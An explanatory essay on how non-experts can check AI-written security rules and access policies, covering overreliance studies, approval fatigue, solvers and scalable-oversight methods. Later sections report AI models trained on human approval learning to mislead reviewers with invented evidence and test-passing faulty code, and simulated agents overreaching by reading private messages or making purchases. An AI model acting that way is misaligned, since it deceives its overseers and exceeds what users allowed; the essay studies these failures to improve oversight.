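Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that most explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. Reading an AI's argument about a passage of text takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so such an explanation gives people little reason to start checking. Explanations should help only when they make checking much easier.

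In one experiment, participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted wrong exits less often.

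The researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too, so the first experiment only partly supported their theory. In later experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow. A drawn route, for example, takes less effort to check than a written list of turns. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

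A simplified version of this reasoning fits a person who reviews security rules. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the rule is faulty. Let h be the chance that checking would reveal the fault, L the loss if the fault gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking is then worth the effort when:

**q × h × L > c**

Suppose the ward manager thinks that one policy in 20 is faulty, expects to spot 40% of faults, and estimates that a fault would take ten hours to fix. The manager can then expect checking a policy to save an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 600 minutes, or 12 minutes. Working through Cedar code for half an hour would take more time than it saves, but reading a two-minute summary would be worthwhile.

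The summary must also make the fault visible, as the drawn route did. If someone has changed "ward" to "hospital" in the nurse policy, the summary might be "A nurse may read the record of any patient in the same hospital," and the manager would see at once that this is wrong. But the AI has to summarise the policy itself. If it summarised the request instead, it would write that nurses may read records on their own ward, and the manager would miss the mistake.

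For the failed-login rule, a good summary brings c close to zero, but h is also close to zero if the manager has never heard of password spraying. A warning raises q and a bonus raises the reward for finding a fault, but neither has much effect when h is close to zero. This may partly explain why all ten marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study missed serious flaws despite a warning and a bonus.

Silent failures weaken the incentive further, because a manager who has approved fifty policies without a complaint will probably conclude that faults are rare and underestimate q.

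### Forcing people to think first

Some tools force people to put in effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

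One group had to decide alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third group saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better without AI.

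People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants who scored high on Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone likes mental effort, also benefited more from the designs than those who scored low. A compulsory pause may therefore be least effective for the reviewers who most need to slow down.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also requires some ability to do the task. Most people can guess which ingredient on a plate has the most carbohydrates, but a ward manager can't draft an access policy in Cedar to compare with the AI's. The manager could, however, write down in advance who should have access to which records.

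### Experience and training

Experience in a field reduces over-reliance without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct on 46% and the inexperienced on only 20%. Without an unaided baseline, we can't tell how much of the error came from automation bias and how much from the difficulty of the images.

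*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

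The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 85%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the doctors who followed a wrong recommendation might have got the case wrong anyway. The course may have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare against. Even after the course, some doctors followed wrong recommendations, although they were judging cases in their own profession.

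A little familiarity with AI might even make reviewers less careful. In a study of national security decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew more. This may be because beginners have seen what AI can do but not enough of its failures. Someone who has used an AI assistant to write a dozen working rules may be in this position.

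This concerns knowledge of AI, whereas the radiologists' advantage came from knowing mammograms. The equivalent for detection rules would be understanding logs and attackers, which a course on writing good prompts doesn't teach.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask for permission before they act. Users may see dozens of these requests a day, and many eventually stop paying attention, the approval fatigue AWS warned about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

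A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones, approves 97% of requests. A careless user who rejects one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones also approves 97%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which shows that they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how carefully they look for danger.

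In a better test, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic was comparing people with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate. Still, the testers were professionals, and most of them approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

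People without a software background did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the user had set, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

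The 34 participants who decided on every action rejected 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and 6% of the necessary ones. Their review cut the share of actions that went beyond the task from 39% of proposed actions to about 21% of approved actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. But Yan's participants had far fewer requests, and each one described a consequence they could judge from everyday life. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and few people would mind that call even though nobody had asked for it.

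Yan also tested whether people would be stricter if they had fewer requests to review. For 44 participants, an AI model approved eight routine actions and left them only ten requests to review, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among participants who reviewed every request.

A third group of 35 people had to set rules before the day began for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a request came up, and then approved 67% of the requests they received for actions outside the task. When automatic decisions are included, 60% of the actions outside the task went ahead.

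Yan assigned people to this third group partly without randomisation, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Setting rules may have made participants feel protected, or choosing "ask" may have made them expect to say yes. The extra step didn't produce stricter decisions, and participants felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

People are poor judges of their own care more generally. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. That is over three times the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command, though the two groups were different people.

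*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 real-world reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give users enough information to judge it; some reports involved both problems. One such request was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows the agent to execute anything in the file, so reading the request more carefully would not tell users what they were approving.

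## Ways to turn the check into one a non-expert can do

Most people can judge whether an assistant should buy a $25 lounge pass, but few can judge whether "python3 setup.py" is safe to run. A reviewer who can't answer one question may be able to answer another. If a ward manager can't tell whether an access policy written in Cedar is correct, a tool could restate it in plain sentences, ask for approval of one requirement at a time, or ask about a single nurse and a single patient. It could also run the policy and show what happens.

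### Putting the code into plain sentences

An AI-written summary may describe the request instead of the code, or leave out the detail that is wrong. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reduces this risk by using fixed rules to turn each grammatical part of Python code into a sentence. Names, numbers and conditions usually carry over unchanged. A language model writes the wording only for parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as calls to software libraries, and the fixed rules still supply the inputs and the order of the steps.

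Under such rules, the hospital's account-locking script might become: "Find the account with the alert's user name. If there is an account, disable the account and create a ticket."

A language model matches each requirement in the request with the sentences in the translation that carry it out. It looks for requirements without a matching sentence, steps nobody requested, and details that differ. The tool then highlights the suspicious lines and asks about them, so users don't have to read the whole translation. They can accept the suggested change, keep the line, or explain what they meant. Other software then checks technical details that most users couldn't judge, such as whether the code uses its libraries correctly.

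Yuan and colleagues tested how many faults such a translation could reveal, using faulty programs written by two AI models. Two experienced programmers judged that the translation made the fault visible in 156 of 191 cases (about 82%) for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 (about 83%) for Claude Opus 4.7. In nearly half of the visible cases, the request had left something unspecified and the AI had made a plausible but wrong choice.

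The two programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, so they knew that a fault existed and roughly where it was. Their figures show how often a reader could find the fault, but a reader without those clues would probably find it less often.

The method's main results have a similar weakness. The share of correct programs rose from 29–73%, depending on the model and the type of task, to 65–94%. But the "users" in these tests were language models that had the reference solution, so they could answer almost any question about what the program should do, which a ward manager can't.

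Yuan and colleagues also tested the method with eight people, four of whom had little programming experience. Each person used it on two tasks and used three rival methods on six others. The participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code. However, the researchers had picked tasks that the AI had got wrong at first, so the study doesn't show how often people would wrongly change a correct program. In the larger tests, more than a third of the tool's questions led to no change in the code. With one model, the tool generated roughly 86 questions per task on programs based on finance papers, enough to bring back approval fatigue.

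For security rules, a faithful translation would expose the change from "ward" to "hospital" in the nurse policy but, like any accurate summary, wouldn't alert a reader to password spraying. A harder test would be the RulePilot rule that never raises an alert because its "stats" command discards the flag that a later line needs. If the translation of "stats" mentioned only the count, every sentence would still sound sensible. The reader could notice the fault only if the translation were designed to list what the command discards.

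### Approving one requirement at a time

A translation comes after the AI has written the code, whereas AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, has a reviewer approve small statements before the policy exists. In their example of the musician's album, band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and fans may stream a track after its release. The app should deny everything else.

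In AutoCedar, an AI model first proposes a vocabulary, such as tracks, albums and bands, and the reviewer approves or rejects each term. The model then works out how the musician's sentences fit together. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer doesn't have to belong to the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The reviewer can say which is right without knowing Cedar. AutoCedar also asks whether the document lists every way to get access, if that isn't clear.

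Next, the model writes a short condition for each sentence, and the reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original. Downloads have three conditions:

| Musician's sentence | Condition in Cedar |
|---|---|
| Band members may download any track | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download any track | `principal.isProducer` |
| No one may download a track that is under embargo | `!resource.underEmbargo` |

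AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into two limits. The floor is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. In this case, the floor consists of downloads by a band member or the producer of a track that isn't under embargo. The ceiling is the same set, because the musician wants to deny everything else. If the musician had left other downloads open, the ceiling would include every download of a track that isn't under embargo, and the policy could allow or deny a fan's download. In symbols, the requests that a policy allows must satisfy

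**floor ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ ceiling**

where "⊆" means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left.

The model writes the full policy only at this point, and software checks it against both limits. To show what happens when a policy fails, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The software returned a counterexample, a specific request that the policy decides wrongly. In this case, the policy allowed a producer who isn't in the band to download a track under embargo. AutoCedar sends the counterexample to the model and tells it to tighten the policy. If a policy denies something in the floor, AutoCedar tells the model to loosen it.

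In the 200-case test, AutoCedar produced 178 correct policies (89%), compared with 132 for direct generation with the same AI model. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were incorrect because the floor or the ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the checks forced the policy to allow too much.

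That leaves about 10% of the finished policies faulty, compared with 34% for direct generation. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier would have reduced that 34% only to about 26%.

All 200 cases came with a correct schema, but for the course registration, conference and healthcare systems, AutoCedar had to build its own from the requirements documents. It decided 268 of 316 access requests correctly (85%), compared with 109 (34%) for direct generation. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its schema couldn't express.

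None of this shows that a ward manager could do the approving, because AutoCedar's reviewer can be a person or another AI model, and in the album example it was a model. Vatsa and colleagues don't say who reviewed the 200 cases, and they write that they haven't yet evaluated human review. They did ask 14 people to compare Cedar code from AutoCedar with code an AI had written directly, and the participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But this doesn't show that they would notice a wrong policy, because choosing the better of two policies is easier.

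A reviewer who has to approve dozens of small statements in a row may also stop reading them, as happened with the dangerous command in Anthropic's test. The conference system's requirements contain 116 sentences about access, and one run on them produced 79 checks.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people handle small decisions like these. It tested Aporia, an assistant that asks yes-or-no questions before it writes code, such as whether a paper's authors should be able to see who reviewed it. Aporia keeps the answers in a list and writes tests for each one. Fourteen people who knew Python added two features to a conference website, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. One feature controlled who could see what on a paper's page.

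Participants then described from memory how their software behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of their points contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one person wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself. Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia's questions had raised issues they hadn't considered.

The questions didn't always make people think. Eleven participants said they didn't always look closely at the tests, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions. That participant also added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website had no data on mentoring or funding. The study measured how well people understood their own software, so someone who correctly described an insecure policy could still get a perfect score.

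### What a solver can prove

AutoCedar can check every possible request because it uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. AWS's Cedar Analysis translates policies into such formulas. To check that a new policy grants no new access, it has the solver look for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies. If the solver finds one, that request is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the result holds for every request that fits the schema, including those nobody would think to test.

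The result depends on an accurate translation into formulas, so AWS used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the translation matches how Cedar behaves. Any violation that Cedar Analysis reports is therefore real, and if it reports none, there are none.

In one of AWS's examples, a photo-sharing app's policy lets users see their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits the policy into separate rules to make it easier to read: owners may see their photos, everyone may see image files, and a "forbid" rule blocks private files. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive, because the "forbid" rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos.

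A comparison can also show that two policies are equivalent, that the new one is more permissive, or that each allows something the other denies. A hospital could use these results to reliably identify the changes that widen access and therefore need a security engineer's review.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, which applies the same approach to AWS's own policy language. AWS uses it to warn customers when a policy opens a resource to the public. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a related AWS technique that summarises a complex policy as a short list of statements about who has access. The summary describes the combined effect of all the lines, which a line-by-line translation does not, so it would show that the broad permission in the earlier storage example makes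 the narrow one irrelevant.

AWS's promise that with Zelkova customers "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies is plausible for questions that apply to every customer, such as whether strangers can read a file. It also holds for contradictions between policies. In an AWS example, one policy lets an agent give gold customers refunds below $100, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first policy has no effect. But somebody has to state that nurses shouldn't read records from other wards before a solver can check whether they can.

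A proof also doesn't show that the data a policy uses is correct. AutoCedar's album policy relies on the field "isProducer". If users can edit that field in their own profiles, anybody can download the album, even though the proof is still valid.

### Answering questions about concrete cases

A counterexample can become a question a non-expert can answer. Suppose an AI has written two versions of the nurse policy, one that requires the nurse and patient to be in the same ward and one that requires only the same hospital. The solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies, and the tool fills in names: "Amina is a nurse in surgery. Omar is a patient in intensive care at the same hospital. Should Amina be able to open Omar's record?"

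If the ward manager answers no, the tool discards the version that compares hospitals, and if yes, the version that compares wards. The manager might also say that it depends, because Amina covers both wards at night. Then neither version is right, and the manager has told the AI about an exception that wasn't in the request.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with database queries. The researchers recruited 11 university students who weren't studying computer science and had never used SQL. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, proposed several queries for each of 240 questions. Their software then built a tiny database on which the queries gave different results, and the students chose the result they thought was right.

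One question was which students have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query returns any first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. The error is hard to see in the SQL, but the software's test database had an Alice Jones with a dog and an Alice Smith with a cat. The query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

Codex's first choice was correct for 59% of the questions. Using the students' answers raised this to 75%, the same accuracy as the database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions without AI help. On average, each question went to two or three students and each test database had only eight records.

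The students did this well although only 72% of their individual answers were correct. The software didn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer but gave it less weight, using Bayes' rule:

**new weight ∝ old weight × chance of this answer if the query is right**

The same method would work for the two nurse policies. Suppose the AI initially gives the hospital version a 60% chance of being right and the ward version 40%, and a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 72% of the time. The reviewer says that Amina should not see Omar's record. The ward version's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288 and the hospital version's becomes 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168, so the ward version's chance of being right rises to 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.168), or about 63%. If a second reviewer independently gives the same answer, it rises to about 82%.

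TiCoder, a similar tool for Python, asks users whether example results are right. It treats each answer as final and removes programs that disagree with it. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to pick the correct program from five AI suggestions, or to say that none was correct. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first judged two example results for TiCoder.

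In another version, participants supplied the results themselves, and their success rate was 64%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. When TiCoder proposed 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, every participant agreed. When it left the answer blank, half of them incorrectly wrote 3. Judging a proposed answer was easier, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed if TiCoder had wrongly proposed 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip questions.

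Zhong and colleagues found a related problem with a question about which recording company was founded first. The database listed the year each orchestra was founded, but not the year its recording company was founded. The right answer was that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but the students didn't have that option, and one reported the problem in a comment. A ward manager's question could have the same defect if the hospital's records don't show who is covering which ward.

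With both tools, users judge only cases on which the AI's candidates disagree. For 12% of the database questions, none of Codex's candidates was correct, so users could not have reached the right query whichever result they chose. Newer models would probably include a correct SQL query more often. But if every candidate for the failed-login rule counts failures per user, as the request implies, nothing would prompt the tool to show users a case of password spraying.

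### Trying a rule on old logs and staged attacks

For a detection rule, a concrete case is a stretch of log. Most non-experts can't read one, but they can still judge what the rule does with it. The hospital could begin by replaying the failed-login rule on last month's logs. Suppose this gives 40 alerts, 36 of them caused by a backup program that keeps retrying an old password. Anyone who knows the hospital's systems would recognise the program and ask for an exception, without reading any ES|QL.

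If the replay gives no alerts, the hospital still doesn't know whether the rule works. The simplest way to find out is to stage the attack that the request describes. Somebody creates a test account and types ten wrong passwords. If no alert arrives, the rule is broken. Nine wrong passwords should produce no alert. A ward manager could run both tests with the IT department's permission.

These tests show whether the rule does what the manager asked, but not whether the request was adequate. To check that, someone has to try attacks the rule would miss, such as one wrong password on each of 20 test accounts, or nine on one account and nine more after a pause. Only a person who knows how attackers guess passwords would think to try these.

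A company without such a person could test rules on recorded attacks, such as the one Splunk offers for AWS login profiles. But a recording contains the field names of the system it was made on, so a rule could pass on the recording and fail on the company's own logs. A live test would reveal that failure. Someone also has to choose recordings that match the threat.

Passing several tests is only limited evidence that a rule works. If a rule catches all 20 variants of an attack that are tested, and those variants are a random sample of what attackers do, it could still miss up to about 14% of attacks (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The miss rate could be higher in practice because attackers look for variants that get through, like the rewordings that evaded many of the Sigma rules.

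Automations need an extra precaution, because a test could lock real accounts. The hospital could replay its script on old alerts with the locking switched off and list the accounts the script would have disabled. If the list includes a surgeon who mistyped a password during a night shift, the manager can see that the script is dangerous. But the replay won't show that an attacker could get a surgeon locked out on purpose, unless such an attack has already happened or somebody stages one.

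### When the vocabulary itself is wrong

A mistake in the vocabulary could survive all of these methods. In the album example, Vatsa and colleagues' AI model gave each album a band and each band a list of members. If it had instead given every user a role, the condition for band members would have been simpler, but it would have admitted members of any band:

```
principal.role == "band member"
```

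A faithful translation of this condition would be "The user is a band member," which matches the musician's own words. A reviewer who compares it with the original sentence has good reason to approve it.

AutoCedar then builds the floor and the ceiling from the approved condition, so both include members of other bands. The solver proves that the policy lies between them. It can't produce a counterexample with a drummer from another band, because this vocabulary can't record which band a user belongs to. If asked whether a band member should be able to download the track, the musician thinks of the right band and says yes.

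Replaying old requests wouldn't expose the mistake while only one band uses the app. A trial in the real app would expose it if a musician from another band tried to download the album, but somebody would have to think of inviting one, and anyone who thought of that could have spotted the problem in the vocabulary.

The hospital's nurse policy has the same weakness if the "ward" field holds the ward of admission. The ward manager takes "same ward" to mean the patient's current ward, and so approves the translation, the condition and every example. Here the nurses who lose access would at least complain, whereas the other bands would have no reason to.

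The musician in this example has the necessary knowledge, because everybody in music knows that there is more than one band. A tool could display the question "Should members of other bands be able to download this album?" whenever a role has no link to a particular album, but the tool or its designer would have to anticipate the problem.

### Which expertise is still necessary

These methods help most when a reviewer doesn't know the rule language. They only partly make up for not knowing the environment, and they hardly make up at all for not knowing about attackers.

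| Method | Rule language | Environment | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | Mostly unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Approval of single requirements | Mostly unnecessary once the vocabulary is right | Necessary, above all for the vocabulary | Necessary |
| Concrete cases | Unnecessary | Necessary to know what the data means | Necessary, unless the tool supplies the attack |
| Replay on old logs | Unnecessary | Partly supplied by the logs | Necessary |
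| Staged attack | Unnecessary | Partly tested by a live trial | Necessary for whoever designs the attack |

This matters less for access policies than for detection rules. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so the musician can list the people who should have access without knowing the tricks others might try. Whoever writes a detection rule has to describe what attackers do, and an attack that nobody describes goes unnoticed. But an access policy still depends on someone who knows how attackers might change the data it relies on, such as the "isProducer" field.

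Checking the vocabulary is also a good use of scarce expertise. Many policies share one schema, so an engineer who knows the hospital's data could check once that "ward" means the current ward and that only the personnel system can change a nurse's role. Ward managers could then approve individual conditions and answer questions about particular nurses and patients. If a new policy needs a term that the schema lacks, the engineer would have to approve it before the manager sees the condition.

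## Whether AI reviewers can make up for missing expertise

Even with plain sentences and concrete cases, someone has to know how attackers work. An AI reviewer might supply that knowledge for a ward manager who has never heard of password spraying, since language models are trained on a lot of writing about security. The manager would then rely on one AI system to check another, without being able to judge either fully.

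Research on scalable oversight studies this situation. Its best-known experiments use reading comprehension, summaries and short programs, but they test the same kind of help the manager would need.

### Experiments in which experts only grade the result

If an AI system surpassed every expert, nobody could tell whether a method of supervising it had worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this that researchers call sandwiching. They choose a task that an AI model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the outcome. A supervision method that works in this test might also work where no experts exist.

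AI-written access policies would suit such an experiment, because the ward manager can't write Cedar and AI models that can write it often get the meaning wrong. A security engineer could grade the approved policies afterwards, and a solver could check whether each one makes the same decision as a reference policy on every possible request.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

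| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with its best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone because they found ways to test its answers. They asked about each option in a new conversation and looked for inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked the AI for a quotation and looked it up. A ward manager could similarly ask about one nurse and one record in a new conversation.

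The participants had a big advantage over the manager because they saw the correct answer after every question and could learn when to trust the AI. The results also leave out two of the ten participants, who had outscored the AI on their own. Even when the exam group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### AI systems that point out faults

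An AI model can help more directly by writing critiques that list what is wrong with a piece of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time when they also saw eight AI-written critiques, so they still missed more than half of the flaws with help. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of the complaints valid in both cases (73% without help, 71% with it), so the extra detections didn't come from accepting every criticism.

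Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. One of their examples involves access control. A program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. After reading that criticism, anyone can see that "/safedir-old/payroll" starts with "/safedir", but few people without security experience would have thought of it.

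*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI critiques of code with reviews by paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, so the AI critiques made up for missing expertise as well as less thorough reviewing.

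CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from its comments and edited them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones. They deleted comments more often than they added their own, and their main contribution was removing false complaints, which they could do because they could read and run the code. A ward manager has less information for judging whether a complaint about a Cedar policy is false.

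### Two AI systems that argue

Debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, gives the judge an opponent's reply to every claim. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions from the same collection of stories that Bowman and colleagues used. The judges couldn't see the story at all, but two copies of an AI model could, and each argued for a different answer. Both copies could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine.

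Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, they were right 78% of the time. More persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because nobody pointed out the flaws in the adviser's arguments.

An assistant that writes a rule and then explains why the rule is right is like the single adviser, except that nobody has told it to defend a wrong answer. A debate would add a second system to find a case against the rule.

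Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story but had the skill to understand it, so a genuine quotation gave them the information they needed. For the nurse policy, the equivalent is an access request that software tests against the policy. If the test shows that the policy lets Amina open Omar's record, neither AI can deny it, and the manager knows whether it should. For the failed-login rule, software can confirm that a sample log raises no alert. But the manager also has to know whether attackers behave as the log shows, and running the rule can't show that.

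### When training rewards approval

Companies often train AI models on human ratings, so that the models produce more of what people rate highly. This can make answers better, but it can also make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both effects by asking people to judge answers from before and after such training. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of this training.)

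On questions about stories, training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people's approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. In a second version that used general ratings of chatbot answers as the reward, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

The researchers also tested programs, which are closer to security rules. The reviewers were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, such reviewers tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues trained the model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote less readable programs, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the reviewers tried. Reviewers misjudged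 46% of the trained model's programs, compared with 31% of those it wrote before training.

If a vendor trained its rule writer on customers' approvals, the same could happen to detection rules. Customers who test only the obvious case would approve rules that alert when Alice adds herself to a group, even if those rules miss Dave adding both himself and Erin.

The models in the experiment were small and reviewers worked under time limits, so the figures don't predict how today's systems would do. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model with planted sabotage did no better than chance on these errors.

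### How well AI models review security code

Research from 2026 supports the early finding that AI models can recognise many faults when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write programs for security-sensitive tasks. They proved that 90 of the programs contained a vulnerability by using a solver to find an input that triggers it. Typically, a program calculated how much memory it needed without checking for numbers too large for the computer to store. They then asked each model to review its own faulty programs, except for one that they lost to a technical failure.

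| Model | Own faulty programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
| Total | 70 of 89 (79%) |

Six established code-checking tools together caught only 2 of the 90. Telling the models to write secure code cut the share of programs with a suspected or proven vulnerability only from 65% to 61%. A separate review therefore seems worthwhile, even when the same model does it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analyser they used, so they have an interest in showing that other tools miss faults.

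The reviews covered only faulty programs, so they give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. Suppose 34% of policies are faulty and an AI reviewer catches 79% of them. If it wrongly rejects 10% of sound policies, about 11% of the policies it approves are faulty. If it wrongly rejects 60%, about 21% are faulty.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions (short sections of a program) and the repaired version of each. They kept the code the same and varied the text around it. In one comparison, they told the model either that recognising safe code avoids delays or that missing a vulnerability could lead to a breach. In another, they told it that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The table shows how many percentage points lower the hit rate was with the reassuring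 text than with the alarming text.

| Model | Delays rather than breaches | "SAFE" rather than "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 36 | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 35 | 41 |
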